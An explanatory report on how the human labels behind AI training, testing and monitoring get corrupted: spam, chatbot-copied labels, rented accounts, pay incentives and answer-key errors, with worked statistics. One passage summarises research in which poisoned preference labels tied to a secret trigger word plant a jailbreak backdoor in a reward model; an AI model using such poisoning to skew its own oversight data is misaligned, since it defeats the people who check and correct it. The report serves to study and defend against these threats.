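# Threats to the integrity of the human labels that AI oversight relies on

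## What human labels do in AI oversight, and what counts as corrupting them

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge what those systems produce. A person picks the better of two answers, marks an output as harmful, or writes the correct answer to a test question. Each recorded judgement is a label, and whoever produces it is a labeller, whether a paid contractor, a hired expert, a reviewer of other people's work or an ordinary user clicking a button. Developers train models on labels, test models against them, and use them to check the automated monitors that watch other models. These uses depend on somebody having looked at the item and reached the judgement that the label records.

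A label does not always record the labeller's own judgment. Some labellers click at random to finish sooner, some paste in a chatbot's answer, some copy one another, and a few may want to change how a model behaves. Honest labellers also make mistakes and often disagree, so a label that looks wrong is weak evidence of misconduct.

### From one comparison to a model's behaviour

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a report for the news site 404 Media, described hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to be asking for, and then rates and critiques a set of responses. One instruction guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and careful people can easily differ about how warm is appropriate.

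OpenAI is the client here. A data vendor, which for some of OpenAI's work is Mercor, usually recruits and pays the labellers, and other contractors review their work. The engineers who train the model are therefore two or three steps away from the people whose judgement they are using. According to a later article by the same reporter, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), a single project can include more than ten thousand contractors, and reviewers look out for labellers who use AI. Several labellers have been fired for it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce as a mix of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people working a second job in the evenings and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

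Suppose the contractor prefers answer A to answer B. In the standard method that choice is a preference comparison, and it joins many thousands of others in the training data of a reward model, which gives each response a score, r, as a prediction of how people would rate it. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

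If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a labeller picks A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. Each vote for A slightly widens the gap between A's score and B's, and each vote for B narrows it. If 73 of 100 labellers choose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. The formula accounts for the 27 who chose B, because it gives the lower-scoring answer some chance of being preferred, but it has no term for labellers who chose without reading the answers.

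In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the trained reward model stands in for the labellers. It scores the language model's responses, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one.

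A label affects a model's behaviour on far more than the prompt it belongs to. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, say the main advantage of RLHF is that a model can learn safe behaviour in general from a few human demonstrations. It can presumably learn bad behaviour in the same way. In the public Anthropic dataset they used, the person who wrote each prompt also chose between the two responses, so each label reflected only one person's judgement. A developer also cannot easily trace a poor model back to a careless labeller. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, point out that the training data mixes many human and AI sources, and that the finished model cannot be used to measure any one person's work.

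### Where else labels matter

Much of the testing of AI systems now relies on grading rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer should meet. For HealthBench, a test of medical advice, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) puts the total at 48,562 criteria. An AI grader then applies them, so a physician's error in one criterion affects the grading of every model tested on that conversation. An error in an answer key likewise affects every model scored against it. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scores models against instructors' reference solutions. When experts in that study wrote rubrics independently, the average rubric had 10.7 criteria, and the count differed by 3.6 between one expert and another.

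People also use human labels to decide whether to trust an AI judge or monitor, and the evidence can be thin. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) checked its judge against one person's preferences on 100 pairs, and the two matched exactly on 64. IT Brief Australia reported that an OpenAI system monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations, which safety and security staff then reviewed. OpenAI argued for the monitor partly by saying that it had caught every interaction that employees reported on their own. That evidence rests on a handful of human judgements, while the system covers millions of cases. There can also be too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with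 the disturbing messages in ChatGPT.

Users also label data, often without realising it. A chatbot can show two answers and record which one the user picks. *Users as Annotators* (2025) examines this source of preference data. Developers also infer users' judgements from their tone. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain a breach of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company uses this signal to decide where to look for breaches and does not train models to improve it.

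### A definition and its hard cases

A label is corrupted if it does not record the labeller's own considered judgement of the item. The corruption rate, ε, is the share of corrupted labels in a dataset. Whether a label is corrupted depends on where it came from, not on whether it is correct.

An honest mistake is therefore not corruption. If a mathematician checks a proof, misses a gap in it and marks it valid, the label is false but not corrupted. A sincere minority view is not corruption either, even if only one labeller holds it. Some open-ended questions hardly have a majority view. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many people's preferences between the same pairs of answers, and on some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly across all the options. Labellers may also interpret the same question differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues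 (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one labeller takes to mean informative and another takes to mean emotionally supportive. Both are reporting what they think, so the fix is to clarify the instructions.

Tiredness is harder to classify because it comes in degrees. Liu and colleagues model a labeller's effort in two ways. In the first, the labeller either pays full attention or picks at random. If attention lapses on one item in five, 20% of the labels are corrupted, although half of the random picks happen to match the answer the labeller would have given anyway. In the second, effort multiplies the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, so with a gap of 1 and effort at one half, the chance of picking the better answer drops from 73% to 62%. Every label is then somewhat less considered, though none is fake. Any cut-off is a bit arbitrary, but the sensible one is probably the point at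 which the labeller stops looking at the item, so ordinary fatigue would count as honest error.

A label that the labeller copied from a chatbot is corrupted even if it is correct, because a developer who pays for human labels wants evidence that does not depend on AI. If the labels are meant to check an AI judge, using a copied label compares one AI with another, and the result will look better than it should. In *TaP* (2025), AI labellers agreed with one another on more than 90% of comparisons, compared with close to 80% for people.

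Labellers sometimes have no judgement to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who had rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and concluded that in 25 of them the content offered no plausible basis for a preference. They report that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, which counts against inattention as the explanation. In another 14 cases the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, from whichever consideration came to mind. Such an opinion is unstable, but it is still the labeller's own and counts as honest. The ratings of the greeting do meet the definition of a corrupted label, though the fault lies with whoever asked the question, so they should count towards ε and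 not against the labeller.

All of this depends on what the labeler was thinking, which no developer can observe. Developers can observe disagreement between labelers, but that is common among people who are doing their best.

### How often honest labellers agree

The rate of agreement depends mostly on the question. When a rubric asks for checkable facts, such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance, agreement is nearly total. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, experts agreed 99.8% of the time. When the question is which of two decent pieces of work is better, agreement falls to between 70% and 80%. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared work from their own occupations, spent an average of over an hour on each comparison, and agreed with each other 71% of the time.

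Two people tossing coins would agree on half of the pairs, so researchers often report kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that labellers achieve. An agreement rate of 71% gives a kappa of (0.71 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Developers sometimes choose hard comparisons on purpose. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare long research reports on more than 5,000 queries, and kept only pairs of strong reports because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious loser. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the label.

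People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much" better, and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better. With so few people, these percentages could easily be ten points off.

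*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether a response met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context in the case more than doubled the odds of a split, but surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Honest disagreement in this dataset therefore came far more from the items than from the physicians, so a labeller who stands out across all kinds of items is worth checking.

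However, errors from honest but unreliable labellers do not necessarily cancel out. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of labellers rated content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. Leaving out the highly inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

These rates determine how easy corruption is to detect. Someone who answers yes-or-no factual checks by tossing a coin will contradict a careful colleague within a few items. On preference comparisons with 71% honest agreement, a careful labeller matches a colleague on about 14 of 20 items and a coin-tosser on about 10, but the coin-tosser will match on 12 or more a quarter of the time by luck. Because honest labellers also disagree, estimates of "noise" in a dataset are not corruption rates. *Optimal Transport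 for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists estimates from 3.6% to 48% for public preference datasets, with 39% for Anthropic's. These figures include carelessness, close calls and differences of taste, so they are compatible with an ε of almost zero.

### Independent, correlated and targeted errors

A labeller's error is independent if it doesn't make other labellers more likely to get the same item wrong. Adding labellers and taking the majority label corrects for such errors. If each labeller is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time.

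A correlated error is one that several labellers tend to make on the same items, because they follow the same vague instruction, share a habit of mind or use the same chatbot. When errors are correlated, extra votes add little information. A common formula puts the effective number of independent votes at n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of labellers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that nine leading AI judges, from seven model families, were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. People who copy their answers from such systems would introduce the same correlation into human labels.

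Targeted corruption is when somebody puts false labels on chosen items to change a model in a specific way. Suppose 1,000 labels in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons are corrupted, so that ε is 1%. If the 1,000 are coin tosses scattered at random, about half match the honest answer and the rest add slight noise to the reward model's scores. If they all come from one chatbot, they tilt the data a little towards that chatbot's preferences. But if somebody puts all 1,000 on a single topic that has only 1,500 comparisons, false labels outnumber honest ones there by two to one, and the reward model learns the reverse of what people think about that topic. An auditor who checked 100 labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would find no false ones more than a third of the time. Rando and Tramèr showed a similar effect in practice, using a secret trigger word instead of a topic. False labels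 on 0.5% of comparisons were enough to make a reward model score the harmful answer higher more often than not when a prompt contained the word, even if the model hadn't seen the prompt before. Producing the effect in the final language model required false labels on about 5% of comparisons, and the reward model's accuracy on ordinary prompts held steady throughout.

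## Spam: labels that carry no information about the item

The crudest way to corrupt a label is to give it without looking at the item. Such a label is spam, and in statistical terms it is independent of the truth. If the question is whether an output is harmful, a spammer is as likely to answer "harmful" when the output is harmless as when it is harmful:

P("harmful" given a harmful output) = P("harmful" given a harmless output)

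Random clicking meets this definition because the clicks don't depend on what the output contains. Always choosing the first option also meets it, since the answer is predictable but would be the same for any item. So does pasting one stock sentence, such as "both responses are clear but the first has more detail", under every comparison. A label pasted from a chatbot is also corrupted, but it usually isn't spam, because the chatbot has processed the item and its answer tends to correlate with the correct one.

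*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) defines spammers solely as annotators whose labels are independent of the truth. This includes people who do not look at the items, bots posing as people, and people who do not understand the labelling criteria. People in the last group may be working hard. Their labels are statistically identical to a coin-flipper's, but they are honest errors, so they do not count towards the corruption rate.

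### The spammer score

Two numbers describe a labeller who answers yes-or-no questions. Sensitivity, α, is the share of harmful outputs that the labeller marks as harmful. Specificity, β, is the share of harmless outputs that the labeller marks as harmless. For a spammer the two always add up to 1, and Raykar and Yu build their spammer score on that fact:

S = (α + β − 1)²

A low score indicates a spammer, and a perfect labeller scores 1. A coin-flipper (α = 0.5, β = 0.5) scores 0. So does someone who always answers "harmful" (α = 1, β = 0) and someone who marks one output in five as harmful at random (α = 0.2, β = 0.8). A labeller who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of output scores 0.6², or 0.36.

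Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute for the spammer score. If only 5% of outputs are harmful, a labeller who always answers "harmless" is right 95% of the time and has higher accuracy than one who reads every output and is right 80% of the time. The spammer score doesn't depend on how common harmful outputs are, so it ranks the two correctly, giving the first 0 and the second 0.36.

The score also reflects how much a developer can learn from a label. Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful. If the 80% labeller marks one as harmful, the probability that it is harmful rises from 10% to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If a spammer marks it as harmful, the probability stays at 10%.

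With more than two categories, the idea is the same. A spammer might answer "safe" half the time, "borderline" a quarter of the time and "harmful" a quarter of the time, whatever the item is. Write α_ck for the chance that a labeller answers k when the truth is c, and C for the number of categories. The score then compares the labeller's habits across every pair of true categories:

S = [1 / (C(C − 1))] × Σ_{c<c′} Σ_k (α_ck − α_c′k)²

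If the labeller's habits are the same for every true category, all the differences vanish and S is 0.

All of this assumes there is a true answer to compare with. For a question of taste, such as which of two poems is better, the closest equivalent is to check whether the labeller's answers depend on the items at all. Even that may not identify a spammer, because someone who read every word may still have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues place answers from people with no opinion at the "no signal" end of their scale.

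### Weak, reversed and part-time labellers

A low-skill labeller's labels, unlike a spammer's, contain some information, and it accumulates across labellers. Someone who is right 60% of the time on both kinds of output scores only 0.04, but if 25 such people label an item and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 85% of the time. A majority vote among coin-flippers is right no more than 50% of the time, however many of them vote.

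Some labellers are reliably wrong. A person who misreads the scale, taking 1 as the best mark instead of the worst, might be right only 20% of the time. Then α + β − 1 is −0.6, and squaring it gives 0.36, the same score as for the labeller who is right 80% of the time. The score deliberately treats them alike, because a developer who notices the reversal can recover the information in full by flipping all of this person's labels. Raykar and Yu call such labellers malicious, though a misreading would produce the same pattern.

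Flipping a labeller's answers works only if the labeller reverses all of them. The score is calculated on the assumption that α and β are the same on every item, and it averages over any differences in the labeller's behaviour. If the 80% labeller deliberately reversed their answers on one topic that made up 2% of the items, their score would fall only from 0.36 to 0.33. A high score is therefore no evidence against targeted corruption, although low scores can be used to find spam.

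The score also cannot separate laziness from lack of skill. Suppose a labeller capable of 80% accuracy reads half the items and clicks at random on the rest, so that half their labels are corrupted. They will be right 65% of the time, for a score of 0.09. A labeller who reads every item and is right 65% of the time gets the same score with no corrupted labels.

### What spam does to a majority vote

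Developers often collect several labels per item and use the majority label. Suppose five people label each item, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 94% of the time. If two of the five flip a coin instead, the majority is right only 82% of the time.

The second figure is the sum of three cases. All three honest labellers are right 51.2% of the time, and the majority is then correct whatever the coins show. Exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, and the majority is then correct if at least one coin agrees with them, which has a 75% chance. Only one is right 9.6% of the time, and both coins must then agree with that labeller, which has a 25% chance. The total is 0.512 + 0.288 + 0.024, or 0.824.

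Three labellers right 80% of the time, plus two others:

| The other two labellers | Spammer score of each | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 0.36 | 94% |
| Nobody (three votes only) | – | 90% |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.04 | 87% |
| Coin-flippers | 0 | 82% |
| Right 20% of the time | 0.36 | 65% |

Adding two spammers is therefore worse than adding nobody, and the developer has to pay them. Reversed labellers do the most damage if nobody notices them, but flipping their labels brings the result back up to 94%. Perhaps surprisingly, adding the two labellers in the 60% row also makes the result worse than three good votes alone. Their labels carry some information, but a simple majority gives their votes the same weight as anyone else's.

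### Scale AI's work for Google

The most detailed public account of spam at a data vendor concerns Scale AI. In 2025 the business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", the company's programme for training Google's AI systems, and Landymore summarised Inc.'s findings for the news site Futurism in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The programme called for experts in the relevant fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with spam, which the documents describe as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

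Of those three, only gibberish is clearly spam in the statistical sense. A labeller who is trying can still give incorrect information. Text from a chatbot usually relates to the question, and vendors now treat it as a separate offence. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes firings for it. Scale AI's staff seem to have used "spam" for bad work in general, so their counts of spammers probably mix several problems.

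Becoming a contributor was apparently easy. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them, and that there were no background checks. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), a blog commentary on Inc.'s article, quotes a former contributor as saying, "They had no authentication at the beginning." The queue manager also recalled that the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, where they spammed every task. There were too few people to track them down. Many spammers still got paid, and some whom Scale AI caught came back by disguising their location.

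To counter spam, Scale AI told staff in memos to reject or remove contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which must have excluded honest labellers too. It also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect chatbot text. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* cites a Business Insider finding that anyone with a link could open the company's project documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's work, and could edit some of the files.

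Scale AI spokesperson Joe Osborne told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards for finding and removing spam before delivery. His claim about safeguards is compatible with much of what Inc. reported, because the former workers were mostly describing what contributors submitted, while Osborne was describing what Google received. The queue manager's remark about understaffing suggests that some spam got through. But neither account includes the amount of spam in the delivered data, so it is impossible to tell whether it harmed Google's models.

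### Rented and resold accounts

Banning spammers works only if each account belongs to one identifiable person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in Facebook and WhatsApp groups for accounts on labelling platforms, including CrowdGen, Prolific and Scale AI's Outlier. Platforms pay according to the customary wages in each country, so an account registered in Europe or North America is worth more than one from Kenya or India. Some people buy such an account, while others work on somebody else's and split the pay with the owner.

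The reporters posed as an account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to whoever did the work. They spoke to six interested people, all from Kenya. One said that a Canadian owner was already giving him 50%. Another said that he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Separately, a man who wanted to open an account in a Spanish resident's name said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work.

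Most of these claims come from people with something to sell, and at least one of them was a swindler. The reporters paid him $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, then another $30 when he asked for it, but he demanded $50 more and never handed over the account. The size of the real market is therefore unknown. Outlier would not say directly whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. The 40 blocked accounts, if they existed, are some evidence that it does deactivate accounts.

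A rented account does not necessarily produce spam. One of the Kenyan workers argued that poor work gets accounts suspended, which would give someone who lives off rented accounts good reason to be careful. But the developer still can't rely on the qualifications on file, because they belong to somebody else. Rented accounts also make bans much less effective. If $70 really did buy an account paying $35 an hour, a banned spammer would earn back the price of a new one in two hours. And a person with 40 accounts could cast several of the five votes on the same item, in which case the 94% figure would no longer apply.

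### How common spam is

Researchers have measured spam less often than one might expect, partly because they tend to discard it. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (*Balancing Quality and Variation*, 2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two that met their requirements, which included keeping the answers of known spammers. One is DICES-350, a 2023 dataset on the safety of conversational AI, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 items on a three-point scale. Its creators classed 19 of the 123, or 15%, as spammers. The other is a 2023 survey in which 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, answered 16 questions about their experience of the work. The researchers classed 40 of them, or 19%, as spammers.

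The classifications behind these figures rest on manual checks, records of things like how people worked, and attention checks, which are questions that test whether someone is reading. A genuine worker can fail an attention check for innocent reasons. Neither figure directly measures independence from the truth, and an opinion survey has no outside truth to measure against.

Raykar and Yu's figures are older and vary much more. Their algorithm estimates each labeller's α and β from the labels alone and discards people who seem to be spammers. They ran it on six datasets that other researchers published between 2008 and 2010. Five came at least partly from Mechanical Turk or similar paid work, and one came from volunteers. The algorithm discarded 12 of 97 people who compared dictionary definitions and 12 of 164 who judged whether one sentence followed from another. In three other datasets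 it discarded at most 4% of labellers.

The highest share was 11 of 39 labellers, or 28%, in a task that asked whether a photograph showed an indigo bunting or a blue grosbeak. Both are blue songbirds, and many people could look carefully and still not know which one they were seeing, so some of the 11 were probably not spamming. Discarding them still helped. The majority vote was right on 76% of the photographs, and the algorithm's answers on 91%. An older method that gave unreliable labellers less weight, without discarding anyone, reached 90%.

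These figures are shares of people, whereas the corruption rate is a share of labels. The two shares are equal in DICES-350 if the spammers spammed throughout, because everyone rated every item. On an open platform, a spammer can label far more items than a careful person, so 15% of the people could supply a third of the labels. The figures also come mostly from crowd workers on small tasks, and may not apply to the experts whom data vendors now hire.

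Fleisig and colleagues also found that most of the known spammers were indistinguishable from ordinary raters, both in how varied their answers were and in how well they scored on two standard measures of reliability. Those who stood out were less random than everyone else and tended to repeat the same answer.

That habit can be worse for safety data than coin-flipping. If 10% of the outputs are harmful and two labellers on the same panel of five are replaced with people who always answer "harmless", the majority is still right 94% of the time overall, as before. But it now recognises a harmful output only when all three honest labellers do, so the share of harmful outputs it catches falls from 94% to 51%.

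## Misaligned incentives: when pay and review reward something other than a true judgement

A spammer skips the reading because skipping it saves time and the buyer often can't tell. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for effort that it cannot observe. A company that buys labels sees only the labels. Labellers have noticed the cheating. Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Scale AI's Outlier platform and wrote that people "tried to cheat and scam the system" and then complained about losing their accounts.

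### When shirking pays

Suppose a label pays w, and judging the item carefully costs the labeller c in time and effort. Let q be the chance that the buyer catches a labeller who guesses, and B the amount that the labeller then loses. A careful labeller ends up with w − c, and a guesser with w − qB on average. Guessing therefore pays when

c > qB

If careful work costs the labeler $2 and the buyer catches 5% of guesses, B must exceed $40 to deter guessing. The wage w cancels out of the comparison, so paying everyone more doesn't change the incentive to guess unless it also raises B.

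Much of B is usually the loss of future work on the platform. For somebody who can replace a banned account for $70, the price AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid a swindler, B is not much more than $70. That is enough when q is 5%, but if q falls to 2%, B has to exceed $100.

The formula also assumes that the buyer never punishes a careful labeller, which is unrealistic for preference comparisons. Suppose the buyer checks 5% of labels by asking a second person, and fines the labeller for any mismatch. At *GDPval*'s 71% rate of honest agreement, a careful labeller mismatches 29% of the time, against 50% for a guesser. Only the difference between those rates deters guessing, so the fine must exceed $2/(0.05 × 0.21), or about $190. Careful labellers would then lose an average of $2.76 per label in undeserved fines, which is more than the care costs them. The buyer would have to raise wages to keep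 them.

Liu and colleagues let the labeller choose θ, the chance that an item gets full attention instead of a random pick, and assume that each extra bit of attention takes more effort than the last. Suppose the effort costs 2θ² dollars per label, so that full attention still costs $2. With q at 5% and B at $40, the labeller does best by setting θ to one half, which corrupts half the labels. This costs the labeller 50 cents in effort and $1 in expected penalties, compared with $2 for giving full attention or none. To get full attention, the buyer has to raise B to $80.

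A company can also offer base pay plus a bonus for passing a test on some number of labels, n. A longer test would quickly remove almost all doubt about who passes if labellers' habits were fixed, but its greater accuracy also lets labellers reduce their effort until they are closer to the pass mark, with little risk of failing. Liu and colleagues prove that if the company wants to keep effort at its ideal level, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 test labels to 100 would cut the variance by a factor of roughly 2.4. The proof assumes that labellers know the contract and calculate their best response to it. Real labellers are probably less calculating, and some take pride in their work.

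### Pressure on people who try

Many labellers want to do the job properly but find that the terms of the work make this difficult. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 in-depth interviews. More than half of the workers who get an estimated time for each task said it is often too short to do the task accurately. When pay is based on the estimate, a worker on the survey's median wage of $15 an hour who spends 15 minutes on a task estimated at 10 earns $10 an hour.

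Respondents also had reasons to accept work they weren't ready for. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they got paid for that time. While 87% said they regularly receive tasks they aren't adequately trained for, a worker who turns one down may have to wait unpaid for another. AWU-CWA is a union and TechEquity an advocacy group, so their respondents may be unhappier than most. Mistakes made in these conditions are mostly honest, but they can damage the data as much as corrupted labels do.

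Pay per task creates a further incentive to rush. Suppose each label pays p, careful work takes 15 minutes and rushed work takes 5, and each rushed label has a chance q of incurring a penalty B. A careful labeller earns 4p an hour, while one who rushes earns 12p minus 12qB in expected penalties. Rushing therefore earns more unless qB is at least two-thirds of p. The penalty needed to deter rushing rises in proportion to the pay per label. If q is 5%, it is about $67 when a label pays $5 and $133 when it pays $10.

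Rewards for matching a reviewer or the majority distort labels in another way. Suppose a doctor notices a dangerous drug interaction in a chatbot's answer, and thinks that only three colleagues in ten would spot it. If she marks the answer harmful, she has a 30% chance of matching a colleague, and if she marks it harmless she has a 70% chance. If she gives in and marks it harmless, the label is corrupted even though she read every word. Agreement between labellers also goes up, so a buyer who treats agreement as a sign of quality will think the data has improved. (Some ways of paying by peer agreement try to remove this motive.)

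Reviewers have incentives too. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, argue that a flat fee per item gives reviewers no reason to reject a borderline one, and that they drift into "lazy consensus". For their own test of AI models' knowledge, they had two people review each question independently and paid a bonus to the one with the higher score, provided that the score cleared a minimum. The minimum is meant to stop two reviewers from agreeing to do very little and share the bonus. Careful reviewing pays for everyone if

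B > ΔC/Δp

where B is now the bonus, ΔC is the extra cost of a careful review and Δp is the smallest amount by which care raises the chance of winning. This is the shirking condition again, with a prize in place of a penalty. If care costs $20 and adds at least 25 percentage points to the chance of winning, the bonus must exceed $80.

Jin and colleagues prove that the scheme beats flat pay. Their model predicts that under flat pay nobody takes care if doing so takes any effort, which seems too pessimistic about reviewers. The way they applied the scheme may also be flawed. They define the score as a weighted sum of marks on six criteria, the same ones reviewers use to mark the question. If the score uses the reviewer's own marks, the bonus goes to whoever is more generous to the question, and the scheme encourages the leniency it was supposed to prevent. It works as intended only if somebody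 else scores the reviews. They also audited a random 5% to 10% of approved questions and penalised both reviewers for a flawed one, which would help in either case.

The same arithmetic applies to vendors. Bianet describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier and similar companies as middlemen who supply experts to AI developers for $150 an hour or more. Suppose a vendor that sells by volume knows that a label it bought for $30 is bad. If the client spots one bad label in twenty, the vendor gains from replacing it only if discovery would cost more than $600. Losing a big client would cost far more, so vendors have good reason to remove faults that clients notice, such as gibberish, but much less reason to look for faults that clients can't see. The strength of this effect depends on contracts that outsiders rarely see.

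### Humanity's Last Exam

Incentives can also leave errors in an answer key. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, built by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the two organisations and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. A question went forward only if several leading AI models failed it. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human review.

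The reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had graduate degrees, but they were not expected to verify a written solution if that would take more than five minutes. Writers could therefore win money and authorship for a question that AI failed to answer correctly, while nobody earned anything by solving it.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. About 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Jin and colleagues give a margin of error of 3.7 points and report that only 26% of the audited questions passed without any change. Before the audit, the exam's organisers had offered to pay for reports of significant errors.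 Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Community Feedback Expansion* announced this bounty, which closed in March 2025.

Phan and colleagues replied with lower but still substantial estimates: experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the whole test and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. With a single reviewer per question, the figure rose to 25%, so some of FutureHouse's 29% probably came from the checkers' own mistakes.

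For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 as written, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the 1,143 had the right answer and only a faulty written explanation. One wrong answer concerned speculative decoding, in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. If the same model does both jobs, it should accept everything, but the answer key gave an acceptance rate below 100% because the writer had confused the theory with small numerical differences in how chips run the calculation.

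Errors like this make models look worse than they are. On text questions where Zhai and colleagues corrected the problem or answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. On the full set of text questions, it rose from 33% to 43%. Human experts made the final corrections, but AI models helped check answers and suggest repairs, so some of the gain could come from moving the answer key closer to the answers models already produce.

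### Why selecting hard questions selects wrong answers

An AI model can fail a question because it is hard or because the answer key is wrong. Let e be the share of wrong keys among all the questions that people write, and f the chance that the models fail a question with a correct key. If they always fail when the key is wrong, Bayes' rule gives

P(key wrong given that the models fail) = e / (e + (1 − e)f)

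If 5% of keys are wrong to begin with and the models fail 20% of sound questions, about 21% of the questions that survive have wrong keys (0.05/(0.05 + 0.19)). With better models that fail only 5% of sound questions, the share rises to 51%. So the same method of collecting questions produces a worse test as AI improves.

For Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of attempts produced a question that the models failed. On the same assumptions, an initial error rate of 5.4% would make 29% of those questions wrong. This estimate is rough because writers could revise a question and try again, and reviewers presumably removed some errors. Revision might also introduce errors, because a writer who keeps changing a question until every model fails may end up with one that has no correct answer, even without intending to cheat.

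Jin and colleagues blame the exam's errors on its incentives, but they also kept only questions that at least three of five leading models got wrong. About a third of their questions then had to be repaired at least once.

Most wrong answers in the Humanity's Last Exam answer key are presumably honest mistakes by the experts who wrote them. The reviewers' approvals are harder to classify. A reviewer who approves an answer without working it out hasn't judged it to be correct, but the rules didn't require that judgement. This becomes a problem when developers treat the approval as if someone had checked the answer.

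### Paying people to solve the question

GPQA is a test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry whose creators paid people to answer the questions as well as write them. One of the creators explains in a post on NYU's website that two experts in the relevant field and three non-experts tried each question, and that the non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers. Because solvers don't know the answer key, they can't do well by simply approving it.

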